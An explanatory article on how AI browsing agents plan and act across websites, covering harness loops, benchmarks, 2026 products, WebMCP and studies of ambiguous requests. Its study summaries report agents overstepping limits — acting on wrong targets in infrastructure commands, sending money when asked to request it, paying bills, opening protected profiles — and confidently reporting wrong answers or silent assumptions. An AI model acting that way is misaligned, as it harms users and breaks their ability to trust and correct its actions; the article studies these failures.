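# How AI browsing agents interpret a request, plan steps and act across websites

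## What a browsing agent is

A browsing agent is a language model connected to a web browser so that it can choose and carry out actions on websites to achieve a user's goal. The user writes a request in ordinary language, for instance to book a table for four on Friday, and the agent tries to make the reservation by opening and reading pages, clicking and typing. Jacob Bank, a vice president of product at Google, used the company's agent to fill in a school-lottery form of more than ten pages for his daughter, according to McNeal (2026), in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*.

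*Introduction to agents* (Klepper and Kulikowski, 2025), written for web developers, defines an agent in general as a system that interprets a request, then plans and carries out actions for the user. It divides an agent into a model, rules, memory and tools. A browsing agent's main tool is the browser, which the model connects to through software that engineers call the harness. The harness sends the model an observation (a description or picture of the current page), carries out the action the model picks, and repeats this until the task ends. It also enforces any limits the developer has set.

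### Chatbots, scripts, programming interfaces and research agents

A browsing agent is most similar to a chatbot, and the same company often sells both. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, explains that a chatbot helps to draft an email, while an agent can in principle receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it. If a chatbot misreads the message and writes an acceptance where the user would have declined, the user has a chance to read the draft and delete it. An agent with access to the mailbox sends the acceptance without that check.

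OpenAI makes this distinction within a single product, its chatbot ChatGPT. Since October 2026, ChatGPT has been able to work in the tabs a user has open in Google's Chrome browser. Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* that its Work mode can send messages, fill in forms and download files in those tabs, while its Chat mode only reads them.

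Developers can bring the user back into the process. Klepper and Kulikowski recommend that an agent ask for confirmation at critical points, such as a purchase or a form with sensitive information. This makes the agent less different from a chatbot, but a difference remains because the agent has by then chosen the shop, the product and the delivery date, and the user may not have watched it make any of those choices.

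Companies used fixed automation scripts to act on websites for years before language models could do so. A programmer writes down each step, such as opening an address, finding the box with a particular identifier, entering text or pressing a button. The script repeats those steps exactly, and if the site's owner moves the button, it usually halts with an error. An agent starts from a goal and works out the steps from whatever page it finds. In Klepper and Kulikowski's example, an agent that finds a recommended book out of stock could take the user to another online bookshop to buy it. But when an agent can't find the right button, it may press a different one that looks about right, and how much that matters depends on what the button does.

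Many sites also offer an application programming interface (API), a set of requests that the site's owner publishes for other programs to use. Through a shop's API, a program sends a product number and a quantity in named fields and gets back an order number or an error code. The program doesn't have to interpret a page, and the owner has decided in advance what the interface permits. A browsing agent instead works through pages designed for people, which is harder but lets it use the many sites that have no suitable API. The two approaches overlap, though. Klepper and Kulikowski count APIs among the tools an agent may use, and mention WebMCP, a proposal in Chrome for letting sites offer agents structured operations alongside the ordinary page.

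Agents can also be classified by who owns the agent and who owns the data. A Google Maps assistant that marks sights in Toronto on Google's own map is a "first-party" agent, and Google can manage its access directly. An outside developer's agent that collects the best restaurants from local newspapers and saves them to a map is a "third-party" agent. It needs several layers of consent to read the newspapers' sites and write to the map service. Most browsing agents are third-party agents, working on sites whose owners had no part in building them.

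Finally, a research agent also opens web pages, sometimes hundreds of them, but it returns a report. Its mistakes, like a chatbot's, appear in text that somebody reads before acting. A browsing agent also spends most of its steps reading, but some of its steps change something on a website. Even an agent that only reads can have some effect, because its search terms leave the user's computer and opening certain links, such as a one-click "unsubscribe", can trigger a change.

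### How a click reaches a website

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that continues the text it receives one fragment at a time. It can only produce text, so the harness converts some of that text into operations in the browser. In a typical case from *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), an account of a year spent running a commercial agent, the model writes a short command with the word "type", the reference number 39 and the text to enter. The harness then finds element 39 on the page and enters the text.

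That numbering is possible because a browser represents a web page as a tree. The site sends a file in HTML, the markup language of the web, and the browser turns it into a hierarchy of elements. For example, a form contains questions, and a question contains a label and a box. Programmers call this hierarchy the Document Object Model, or DOM. It is usually far more cluttered than the page looks. Vardanyan shows the markup for one form field, a box for "Total Weight (kg)", which runs to more than 100 lines of nested containers and styling codes. Browsers also keep a simplified version for screen readers, the accessibility tree, which lists elements by role and label. The same field takes up two entries there, a heading and a required text box. Some agents work from a tree of this kind, others work from screenshots, and Vardanyan's combines the two.

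A browser displays a local copy of a web page. When a user opens an address, the browser sends a request to the site's server, the computer that stores the site's data, and the server sends the page back. By convention, requests that fetch something use the GET method, and requests that send data to be stored commonly use POST. Filling in a form usually changes only the local copy, though some sites save each entry as the user makes it, before the user presses the submit button. Pressing that button sends a request, and the server writes an order or a message into its database. Closing the browser afterwards does not undo this.

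The server also has to identify which account an order belongs to. Web requests are independent of one another, so after a user logs in, the server gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that includes a hard-to-guess code. The browser attaches the cookie to every later request to that site, and the site treats those requests as coming from the account's owner. An agent working in that browser sends the same cookie, so the site records its clicks as the user's.

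After login, the cookie also matters more than the password. *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* (Voorhees, 2026) describes an OpenAI service in which the agent uses a browser on a remote computer. The user types the password into a secure form that the model cannot see, and the service keeps the cookies but not the password. After signing in to two sites from an iPhone, Voorhees could use the agent on both from a Mac without logging in again.

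Browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which generally stops code on one site from reading data on another. An agent that reads the user's email in one tab and types into a form in the next routinely carries information across that boundary. Vardanyan, citing analyses by security companies, treats this as bypassing a protection that ordinary browsing relies on. Users do the same thing when they copy a booking number from an email.

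### Benchmarks, sandboxes and live sites

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, so that researchers can compare agents. The main choice in building one for browsing agents is whether to use live websites or copies of them.

In a sandbox, researchers run their own copy of a shop or forum, with invented customers and stock, so the agent can buy, post and delete without affecting real people. They can then check the shop's database for the right order and reset everything so that the next agent starts from the same state. On live sites, prices change and items sell out, and researchers can't reset the site between runs. They also can't responsibly let an experimental agent place hundreds of real orders, so live tasks tend to stop at finding information. Scoring is harder too, because researchers can't check the site's database. It is often done by a person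 or by a judge model, a second language model that decides from the record of the run whether the agent did the task.

WebVoyager is a well-known benchmark that uses live websites. Vardanyan reports that its original agent completed about 59% of the 643 tasks and that a later open-source system, Browser Use, completed 89.1% of 586 tasks. Browser Use's developers had dropped several dozen tasks that became impossible as the sites changed, so the two scores come from slightly different sets of tasks. A frozen sandbox avoids this problem.

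Sandboxes mainly leave out the practical obstacles of real use. The day after OpenAI introduced its remote browser, Voorhees could not get it to work in Safari on a Mac. Some sites' security measures blocked the login, and at other times the agent asked Voorhees to take over in a window that had frozen. One site required a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, which Voorhees had to solve by hand. Once past the login, the agent fetched and analysed the data as asked. This is one reviewer's experience of a new feature, but a sandbox that provides a ready-made login would not have revealed these problems.

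Vardanyan goes further and argues that high benchmark scores give limited evidence about long tasks in real, logged-in accounts, where "a single wrong action can cause irreversible damage". Vardanyan founded the company whose agent the paper describes, and has an interest in concluding that architecture matters more than the model. The paper also uses a benchmark result to support its own agent, which scored about 85% on WebGames, a set of 53 browser challenges, compared with roughly 50% for earlier agents and 95.7% for people. Still, the narrower claim about the limits of benchmark scores seems right. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that OpenAI has since built LifeVal, a measure closer to daily life that includes booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists.

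### From World of Bits to the consumer products

Research on such agents started well before language models could drive them. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy, Fan et al., 2017) gave programs a screen, a keyboard and a mouse and used human demonstrations and trial and error to train them on small web tasks, such as clicking a particular button or choosing a date. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton, Balaji et al., 2021), from OpenAI, gave the language model GPT-3 a text-only browser with commands to search, follow links and quote passages, and trained it to answer questions with references. It could not fill in forms, so it is as much a precursor of today's research agents as of browsing agents. Two benchmarks from 2023 then shaped much later work. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu, Zheng et al.) collected more than 2,000 tasks on 137 real websites, along with the steps people took to do them, and tested whether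 a model could predict each step from a saved copy of the page. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu, Zhu et al.) built working sandbox sites, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service, and set 812 tasks on them. The best agent in the paper, which used GPT-4, completed about 14% of the tasks, compared with about 78% for people.

Consumer products followed within two years. In October 2024, Anthropic released a "computer use" capability that let its Claude models click and type, and Google showed a research prototype, Project Mariner, that December. OpenAI released an agent called Operator in January 2025 and absorbed it into ChatGPT in July. The same month, the search company Perplexity announced Comet, a browser with a built-in agent. Anthropic's Chrome extension, Claude for Chrome, followed in August, and OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October.

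### Products in use in late 2026

Several of those products have already been discontinued. Google closed Project Mariner in May 2026. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would combine Atlas, the ChatGPT application and its coding tool Codex in one desktop application. Hale (2026) reported in July, in *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*, that OpenAI would withdraw Atlas, and the company shut down the separate browser on August 9.

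OpenAI's agents are now available in ChatGPT. Besides Work mode, the company launched "dots" in September 2026, assistants that keep running between conversations. Each dot has its own computer and works across the apps that the user connects, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). On December 2 the company extended dots from the $100-a-month plan to the $20 one, and to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. Dots can also now sign in to websites with a password manager, according to Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026). In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot takes on a task that nobody specifically requested: it notices that a television the user bought weeks ago has become $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

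Google has two connected products, auto browse and Gemini Spark. Auto browse carries out multi-step tasks in Chrome, and *The new era of browsing* (Tabriz) presented it as part of a larger update built on Google's Gemini 3 model. McNeal reports that it reached Android in May 2026 and, in December, subscribers to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India. Spark, a personal agent that Google launched on May 19, later gained access to auto browse. With permission, it can use the user's logged-in accounts and saved passwords to schedule apartment viewings or start a flight booking (Coimbra and Dsilva, *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome*). At the time of that change, neither the new feature nor Spark's wider release covered the European Economic Area, Nigeria, Switzerland or the UK, according to PPC Land's *gemini spark blocks eu and uk users as google adds 160 countries*.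 In October, Google began to merge Spark into the main Gemini chat (Li, 2026, *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app*).

Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, launched Muse on September 8, 2026, at first only for adults in the United States. People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and Meta advertises that it can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for the user. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, it runs on a dedicated secure computer with its own browser. By contrast, Anthropic's Claude works in the user's Chrome browser through the extension, and Perplexity's Comet is itself the browser the user sees.

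A browsing agent can run in the user's own browser or in a remote one, and Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes how the two differ for Spark. In the user's own Chrome, Spark can use logins from the password manager, but the device has to stay awake. In a remote browser, Spark keeps working after the user shuts the laptop, but when a site asks for a login, it stops until the user signs in by hand.

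## The loop that turns a request into browser actions

Suppose a user types, "Order a replacement filter for our fridge, under $40, here by Friday." The agent has to work out which filter fits, check the price and delivery date, and complete the checkout. No single browser command can do all this, so the harness runs a loop in which the agent repeatedly observes and acts.

### The loop as a decision process

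Researchers often describe this cycle as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of repeated choices in a world that the chooser sees only in part. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the chosen action, however the situation came about. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TIMEWARP*, use this model for a benchmark that tests agents on old and new versions of the same websites. With the user's goal written as a separate symbol, its parts are:

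- The state, *s*, is everything about the website that affects what happens next, including what no visitor sees, such as the shop's real stock count.
- The observation, *o*, is the model's view of the current page.
- The action, *a*, is one operation in the browser, such as a click.
- The history, *h*, is the record of earlier observations and replies in the same run.
- The goal, *g*, is the user's request.
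- The policy, π, is the rule for picking the next action. In a browsing agent, this is the language model.

At step *t*, the model picks an action like this:

*aₜ* ~ π( · | *g*, *hₜ*, *oₜ* )

The model draws its next action at random, with probabilities that depend on the goal, the history and the current observation, so two runs of the same request can differ. The action moves the website from state *sₜ* to *sₜ₊₁*, and the harness makes a new observation from the result.

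Ishmam and Marino treat the website's response to an action as fixed, which is reasonable for a sandbox. On a live site, another customer may buy the last filter between two steps, and the same click then has a different result.

*AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (Shahnovsky and Dror, 2026) uses the same model but represents the state by the page's accessibility tree. This is convenient, but it blurs the distinction between what the agent observes and the actual state, which matters for orders and messages. When a page shows "Thank you for your order", the agent observes those words but only infers that the order exists as a record in the shop's database.

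### One turn of the loop, and how a run ends

A language model doesn't remember earlier calls, so each call has to include everything the model needs. This usually includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, a list of available actions, some record of earlier steps and the latest observation. In Google's developer guide *Computer use*, the application sends the prompt, its settings and a screenshot. The reply contains a suggested action and, with Gemini 3 models, a stated reason for it.

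The harness then runs the reply. It is ordinary code, so it checks whether a click makes sense only if a developer has written that check. In the loop from OpenAI's *Computer use*, the reply can contain several actions, which the harness runs in order before it captures the updated screen and sends it back. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes similar batches, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. Batches save time, but the model chooses the second action before it receives a screenshot showing the effect of the first. If the click opens a pop-up, the text may go into the wrong box.

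A run normally ends when the model treats the task as finished. Some action sets include a finish action for this. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's loops, the run ends when the model responds without requesting an action, so a question to the user ends it just as a final report does.

Developers also set limits, because a model may otherwise go on indefinitely. Sample code from Anthropic stops after ten rounds by default. Mostafa and Saha (2026), in *RUNAGENT SUPERBROWSER*, give their agent 50 steps and five minutes per task. The original WebArena experiments also stopped a run after three invalid actions in a row, or when the agent kept repeating one action on an unchanged page, since both usually mean the agent is stuck.

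The right limit depends partly on the model. Mostafa and Saha ran eight models on one task with the same harness, and all eight succeeded, but they needed between 27 and 53 tool calls. A limit that is ample for one model can stop another before it finishes. Reaching the limit also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If the agent ordering the fridge reaches the limit after pressing "Place order" but before reading the confirmation page, the shop has the order and the user gets a failure message.

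### The actions an agent can choose from

Most action sets cover the same basic operations:

- Look: take a screenshot, zoom in or list the page's elements.
- Click: press a button, link or checkbox.
- Type: enter text or press a key such as Enter.
- Navigate: open an address directly, or go back.
- Switch tabs: open, close or move between tabs.
- Finish: end the run and report to the user.

Real tool sets are longer. Anthropic provides 17 tools for computer use, and SuperBrowser, Mostafa and Saha's agent, has 36, including ones for uploading files and solving CAPTCHAs. OpenAI also shows developers a looser arrangement, in which the model writes JavaScript to control the browser. In its sample instructions, OpenAI tells the model to check the screen after a short group of actions, because one piece of code can click through several pages.

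Many shops and listing sites put the search terms and filters in the page's address, so an agent that knows the pattern can navigate to the filtered results in one step. But the model may invent an address that looks right. Mostafa and Saha found that navigation failed most often because of made-up filter addresses. The agent lands on an empty page or the wrong results and, if it doesn't notice, may confidently report a wrong answer. In their comparison of models, one agent looking for rabbits to adopt in Chicago opened an address for a different country. It recovered because the harness made it look at the new page before going on.

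### Memory on long runs

In the formal model, the history contains every earlier observation. In practice that is too much text, so Ishmam and Marino keep only the latest observation and the language model's earlier replies. This works as long as those replies include the information the model will need later. If a page shows a delivery date and the model doesn't mention it in its reply, the date is no longer in the history two pages later.

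The agent can also lose track of the goal itself. Shahnovsky and Dror describe "context drift", in which recent material displaces the original request over many steps. After 20 steps of comparing filters, an agent may still compare them well but no longer apply the $40 limit.

SuperBrowser is a detailed attempt to deal with both problems. It splits the work between three roles, all of which can run on the same language model:

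- The orchestrator sorts the request. Fixed rules score its wording, and a factual question goes to a search program while a booking or purchase goes to the browser. Mostafa and Saha added this step because many errors came from agents starting the wrong kind of task, such as opening a browser session to look up the capital of Norway.
- The planner checks progress every four steps, and whenever the worker signals that it may be done. It writes the next steps, and only the planner can declare the task complete.
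- The worker chooses the clicks and typing, up to five actions at a time. If an action changes the page, the harness drops the rest of the batch.

The roles share a record called the ledger. It holds the goal, the plan, the last three steps, a set of facts and a list of dead ends. Each dead end includes the address where the attempt failed and the cause. Before every model call, the harness deletes all but the two latest screenshots and shortens each old error message to one line in the list of dead ends. Once a run passes 30 messages, the harness also blanks the content of every message older than the last five turns. The goal stays in the ledger throughout.

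On one 20-step shopping task, this kept the model's input between about 11,000 and 22,000 tokens (fragments of text), compared with about 80,000 when the agent kept everything. Its effect on accuracy is much less clear. Mostafa and Saha credit the design for a success rate of 89.47% on 66 hard tasks, but they haven't yet tested the agent with individual parts removed. The figure is also odd, because no whole number of successes out of 66 gives 89.47% (59 would be 89.39%).

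A short memory can cause mistakes. The worker has only the current subgoal, the last three steps, the five most recently used facts and the dead ends for the current page. If the subgoal is "add the filter to the basket" and the price limit isn't among those five facts, the worker could add a $55 filter. The planner has the full goal and should catch this, but it may not run for another few steps. That delay is harmless while the filter is only in the basket, but much more serious if the worker places an order.

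### Shell commands and declared tools

Instead of clicking through pages, an agent can use a website through commands like those of a shell, the text interface programmers use to search and read files. In *WEB$HELL*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) built software that converts each web page into labelled objects and stores them like files. The agent can then search the stored pages, read part of one, or run an action on the live site, such as submitting a form. Each object has an address, a value and links to related objects, so a price stays connected to its product. After an action, the software stores the new version of the page and keeps the old one for reference.

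The links matter because searching for a few words can hide the controls around them. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, an agent had to find an old article in a news archive. A comparison system showed the site's search form as a text box and a button with no labels, and the agent pressed "load more" until it ran out of turns. Web$hell kept the form's label, and its agent used the form to search.

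On the WebArena-Verified benchmark, Web$hell completed 67.9% of the tasks, compared with 57.8% for a system that combined search, browser and file tools. It also averaged 15 turns on navigation tasks, compared with 24 for the other system. But the main comparison leaves out a system with only search and browser tools, which had completed 74% of a preliminary sample of 100 tasks from the same benchmark. So the results support Web$hell as a better way to add file-style access, but don't show that it completes more tasks than ordinary browsing with a search tool.

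Website owners can also help agents by using the WebMCP proposal to declare tools on their pages. Each tool has a name, a description and a list of the inputs it accepts. *Imperative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026) gives the example of a tool called "book_flight", which takes a flight's identifier and the number of passengers. The agent fills in those two values, and the site's own code books the flight. In a demonstration from Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP*, an agent booking an appointment chooses among three tools instead of interpreting more than 40 page elements.

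This removes much of the guesswork about which button to press. Chrome for Developers (2026) calls it more reliable than clicking, where each step is open to interpretation. The agent can still choose the wrong flight. A site can label a tool "consequential" so that the browser asks the user first, but the label is off by default, and if a developer forgets to add it, a purchase tool looks like any other. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a separate safeguard, in which ChatGPT asks for confirmation before purchases whether it uses a site's tool or clicks.

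WebMCP is in use but still experimental. In June 2026, Chrome began an origin trial, a public test in which websites can enable an unfinished feature for their visitors. In August, OpenAI added support to ChatGPT's desktop app, and the e-commerce company Shopify put ten tools on all shops built with its standard templates, according to Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*. Shopify's checkout tool takes the customer to the checkout page but doesn't complete the purchase. Neither OpenAI nor Shopify had published completion or error rates at that point.

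Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP API updates* shows that the trial was still running in late November and the interface was still changing. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* specification is a draft outside the formal standards process. Search Engine Journal reported that the developers of WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari, opposed the proposal and that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was neutral. In November, the unofficial guide *WebMCP* listed both positions as under discussion. For now, an agent still needs to be able to click through most sites, and ChatGPT can fall back on clicking when a page offers no suitable tool.

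### The fridge filter, step by step

The invented example below shows how the loop handles the request from the start of the section. In it, the day is Tuesday and the user is signed in to a shop they have used before. Some steps contain two actions.

| Step | Observation | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An empty tab | The request doesn't name the fridge. An old order might show which filter fits. | Open the shop's order history |
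| 2 | A list of orders with a search box | Search is quicker than scrolling. | Type "fridge filter" and press Enter |
| 3 | One match, an R-7 filter bought in March | The same filter should fit again. | Click the R-7 |
| 4 | The R-7 page, with a six-monthly subscription at $31 selected and a single purchase at $33 | The user asked for one filter. | Select the single purchase and click "Add to basket" |
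| 5 | A basket with the R-7 and a cookbook | The cookbook isn't part of the request. | Click "Save for later" beside the cookbook |
| 6 | A basket with one R-7 at $33 | The basket is right. | Click "Checkout" |
| 7 | The checkout page, with free delivery on Monday selected and Friday delivery for $5 | Monday is too late. Friday makes the total $38. | Select Friday delivery |
| 8 | A total of $38, arriving Friday, to the home address | This is within the limits, but the next click spends money. | Ask the user to approve the order |
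| 9 | The user's approval and the same checkout page | Nothing has changed since the question. | Click "Place order" |
| 10 | A confirmation page with an order number and Friday's date | The shop has accepted the order. | Finish and report the number, price and date |

The least certain decision is in step 3, where the agent assumes the household still has the fridge it had in March. Nothing on the later pages tests this, and by step 8 the user sees a correct price, date and address. Unless the agent mentions where it got the part number, the user may well approve a filter that doesn't fit.

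Steps 4 and 5 also change the basket, which this shop stores on its server, before the user approves anything. If the user says no in step 8, the basket still contains the filter and no longer contains the cookbook.

With WebMCP tools for search and the basket, the agent could replace several of the middle steps with a few calls. It would still have to work out which fridge the user meant. The table below lists the main points where errors can enter a run like this.

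| Point | How an error can enter |
|---|---|
| Request | The agent takes "our fridge" to be the one from an old order, but the household has since replaced it. |
| Page reading | The agent reads the $31 subscription price as the price of a single filter. |
| Plan | The agent settles on a shop before checking whether it can deliver by Friday. |
| Choice of element | The agent means to press "Save for later" but presses "Delete" beside it. |
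| Final submission | The page responds slowly, so the agent presses "Place order" again and buys two filters. |
| Completion report | The agent reports a successful order although the shop declined the card. |

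## What the user said and what the user wanted

In the fridge-filter request, the user didn't say which fridge they had, so the agent took the part number from an old order. People often leave out details that seem obvious to them. The user's intent, meaning what they want, usually includes details missing from the request, which the agent has to find elsewhere.

### The parts of an intent

Suppose a user types, "Book me a hotel in Lyon for the conference, under €150 a night." The user's intent has five parts, and the request states only some of them.

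| Part | What it settles | In the Lyon request |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The change the user wants | A hotel room in Lyon |
| Constraints | What rules an option out | The price limit, and the conference dates, which the user doesn't give |
| Preferences | Which of the remaining options is better | Nothing, though the user may want a short walk to the venue |
| Scope | Which accounts, items and sites the agent may touch | Nothing about the work or private account, or about searching email for the dates |
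| Completion | The result that counts as done | "Book" suggests a firm reservation, but the user may expect to choose from a shortlist first |

The same words can express a constraint or a preference. "Under €150" may be an employer's limit, or a hope that the user would give up for a better location. Scope, by contrast, limits what the agent does to get the result, so an agent can find the ideal hotel and still violate the scope by charging the wrong card.

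Researchers define these categories differently. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses three. The "goal" includes what counts as done, and the "context" covers the inputs and sources the agent needs. The "constraints" are mostly rules about what the agent may open or do, so they are similar to scope in the table above.

### When a request is underspecified

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) calls a request underspecified when the request and the available context together don't settle a single intended sequence of actions. For example, the user's calendar settles the dates for the Lyon request if it shows one conference in Lyon, but not if it shows two.

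Taken literally, this definition covers almost every request, since an agent can press Enter or click "Search" and no user intends one rather than the other. It is only useful if it ignores differences that the user wouldn't care about. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a practical test for a web-shopping agent, in which the model judges whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option or more likely has a specific wish they failed to state.

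What a user wants can be hard to judge, partly because users don't always know in advance what they will care about. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people doing 400 web tasks together with an agent. Participants reported that they often didn't mention a preference, such as the brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent act against it.

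### Ambiguous wording and misread requests

Ambiguity is a property of the words themselves, and context can make it harmless. In "Reorder the coffee and the filters I bought in March," the phrase "I bought in March" may apply to both items or only to the filters. If the user has only ever ordered one kind of coffee, both readings lead to the same basket, so the request is ambiguous but not underspecified. If the user switched to another coffee in June, the two readings may lead to different baskets, and the agent has to choose between them. The toothpaste request is the reverse case, since its wording is clear but it doesn't name a brand.

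A misreading is an error about something the user did state. In an example from She and colleagues, a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel. The request contains all the information the agent needs, but the agent calls a tool that sends Daniel $30 instead.

The two kinds of error are easy to confuse after the fact. Guo and colleagues grouped an agent's failure to follow a stated limit (shoes "under $100") with the case of the missing toothpaste brand, because both times the user stepped in over a preference. But the shoe buyer had already given the limit, so a question about it would only have annoyed them.

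She and colleagues also describe an agent that is asked to "handle" some payment requests and pays the overdue ones. "Handle" could equally mean rejecting the requests or reporting them to the user, and even a careful reading of the word wouldn't tell the agent which the user meant. They class this as an unjustified choice of interpretation, separate from picking the wrong tool or filling in the wrong value, and propose checking whether the request and context support each action.

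### What agents do when something is missing

Huang and colleagues measured how different gaps in a request affect agents on the same tasks. The 48 tasks, adapted from two benchmarks, include counting the lines in a file, writing a sales report and scheduling a meeting. Each task has a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, context or constraints are vague or missing. Two DeepSeek models, two OpenAI models and GLM-5.3 each ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in all. The agents used software tools in a sandbox, not web pages.

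A run counted as a success only if the agent finished the original task and kept to its original constraints, including any that the incomplete request left out. With complete requests, 76.5% of runs succeeded. The table gives the results for incomplete requests.

| What was unclear | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Asked the user something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, vague | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
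| Goal, missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context, vague | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context, missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints, vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints, missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Agents asked questions most often when the goal was missing and least often when the constraints were missing. This is probably because an agent can't get far without a goal, while a missing constraint doesn't stop it and so gives it no reason to ask. Agents finished the task about as often without the constraints (77.5%) as with them (77.0%).

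The zero in the last row probably overstates the problem, though. The complete version of the scheduling task forbids the agent to open protected profiles. The version with missing constraints drops this ban and encourages the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opens the profiles is then following a hint in the request, but it fails for breaking a rule it was never given.

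The completion rates in the goal rows are low partly because nobody answered the agents' questions. Huang and colleagues estimated how often the agents would have succeeded with full answers by substituting each agent's results on the complete version of the task. Success with a missing goal would rise from 12.5% to 36.6%, but success with missing constraints would reach only 3.2% because so few agents asked.

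*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines uncertainty about which object the user means, which matters more directly for orders and messages. Its 69 tasks are infrastructure commands, such as deleting a branch of code, restarting a service or rolling back a release. Each task has 32 versions, which vary in how clearly the prompt states the action (four levels), how precisely it identifies the target (four levels) and how far a mistake would spread (two levels), for a total of 2,208 prompts.

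Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-V4 ran in an open harness called OpenCode. Claude Haiku 4.5 also ran in Claude Code, and Codex-5.1-mini in Codex, which are their makers' own harnesses. No agent had to ask for approval. After each run, a fixed program compared the system with its earlier state to identify what the agent had changed.

The clearest prompts name a unique target, while the vaguest use a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that did the right thing and nothing more fell from 67.9% with the clearest prompts to 8.6% with the vaguest, and the share that acted on a wrong target rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Agents acted in 71% of runs with the clearest prompts and about 60% with the vaguest, so wrong-target actions rose from about 7% of all runs to about 45%.

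These figures reflect the agents' willingness to guess more than their skill with the tools. If a phrase fits four branches equally well, a guess is wrong three times out of four, whichever model makes it. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, probably because they could see the candidates and ask which one the user meant. But the possible damage hardly changed how often they acted, which was in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and 64.0% when it would spread to shared systems.

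The agents in this test typed commands instead of browsing web pages, and they ran without the confirmation that many browsing products require before a purchase. The percentages therefore don't transfer to browsing agents, but the same ambiguity can occur on websites. If a user with three open orders writes "cancel the old order", the phrase could fit more than one of them, and the shop will accept a cancellation for any. A separate test on websites would be needed to show whether browsing agents give as little weight to the possible damage.

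An agent may guess what a user wants with or without detecting that it is guessing. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, distinguished these cases for research agents. They began with three junior researchers who rephrased their questions until an agent's answer satisfied them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained something the first lacked. In those cases, the first question most often lacked a limit such as a period or population (45%), followed by a precise technical term (37%) and a preference about the answer (33%).

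Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions and gave the edited questions to three agents. A judge model sorted each response by whether the agent asked the user, stated an assumption and continued, or did not acknowledge the missing detail. The table shows results for ResearchQA, one of the three benchmarks, with all three kinds of detail removed.

| Agent | Asked | Assumed | Didn't notice |
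|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

The mix of responses depends on the benchmark's questions. On another benchmark, 51% of DR Tulu's responses included a stated assumption, but still only 1% included a question to the user.

On ResearchQA, scores for how well the answers met the original need fell by 60% to 65%. On the two benchmarks where Wen and colleagues could check citations, the cited sources supported the claims roughly as well as before, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect a problem. One original question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. Given a version that didn't mention surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs.

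In three of four comparisons, answers lost more quality when the agent stated an assumption than when it noticed no gap in the request. This may be because agents only notice the larger gaps. The reader of a report can see a stated assumption and reject it. But if a browsing agent first mentions its assumption in its final message, the user sees it only after the agent has placed the order.

### Whether stronger models will remove the problem

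The case for expecting better models to fix this can be set out in four steps:

1. An agent acts against the user's intent because it fails to work out, from the request and the context, what the user wants.
2. Stronger models are better at working this out.
3. Where the request and context don't settle the matter, a stronger model will notice, and will ask or stop.
4. So errors of this kind will disappear as models improve.

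Premise 2 is plausible, and for misreadings it is probably enough. The user who asked to request $30 gave the agent everything it needed.

A more capable model still can't supply a fact the user never gave, which is a problem for premise 1. Suppose that, among users who would send the Lyon request with the same calendar and booking history, 60% want a refundable room and 40% want the cheapest one. The model receives identical input from both groups, so its policy π( · | *g*, *h*, *o*) gives both groups the same probabilities. If it picks the refundable room with probability *q*, its expected success rate is 0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*), which is never more than 60%. With more options, the maximum is the share of users who want the most popular one. A stronger model can learn those shares and reach the maximum, but the agent can exceed it only by obtaining more information.

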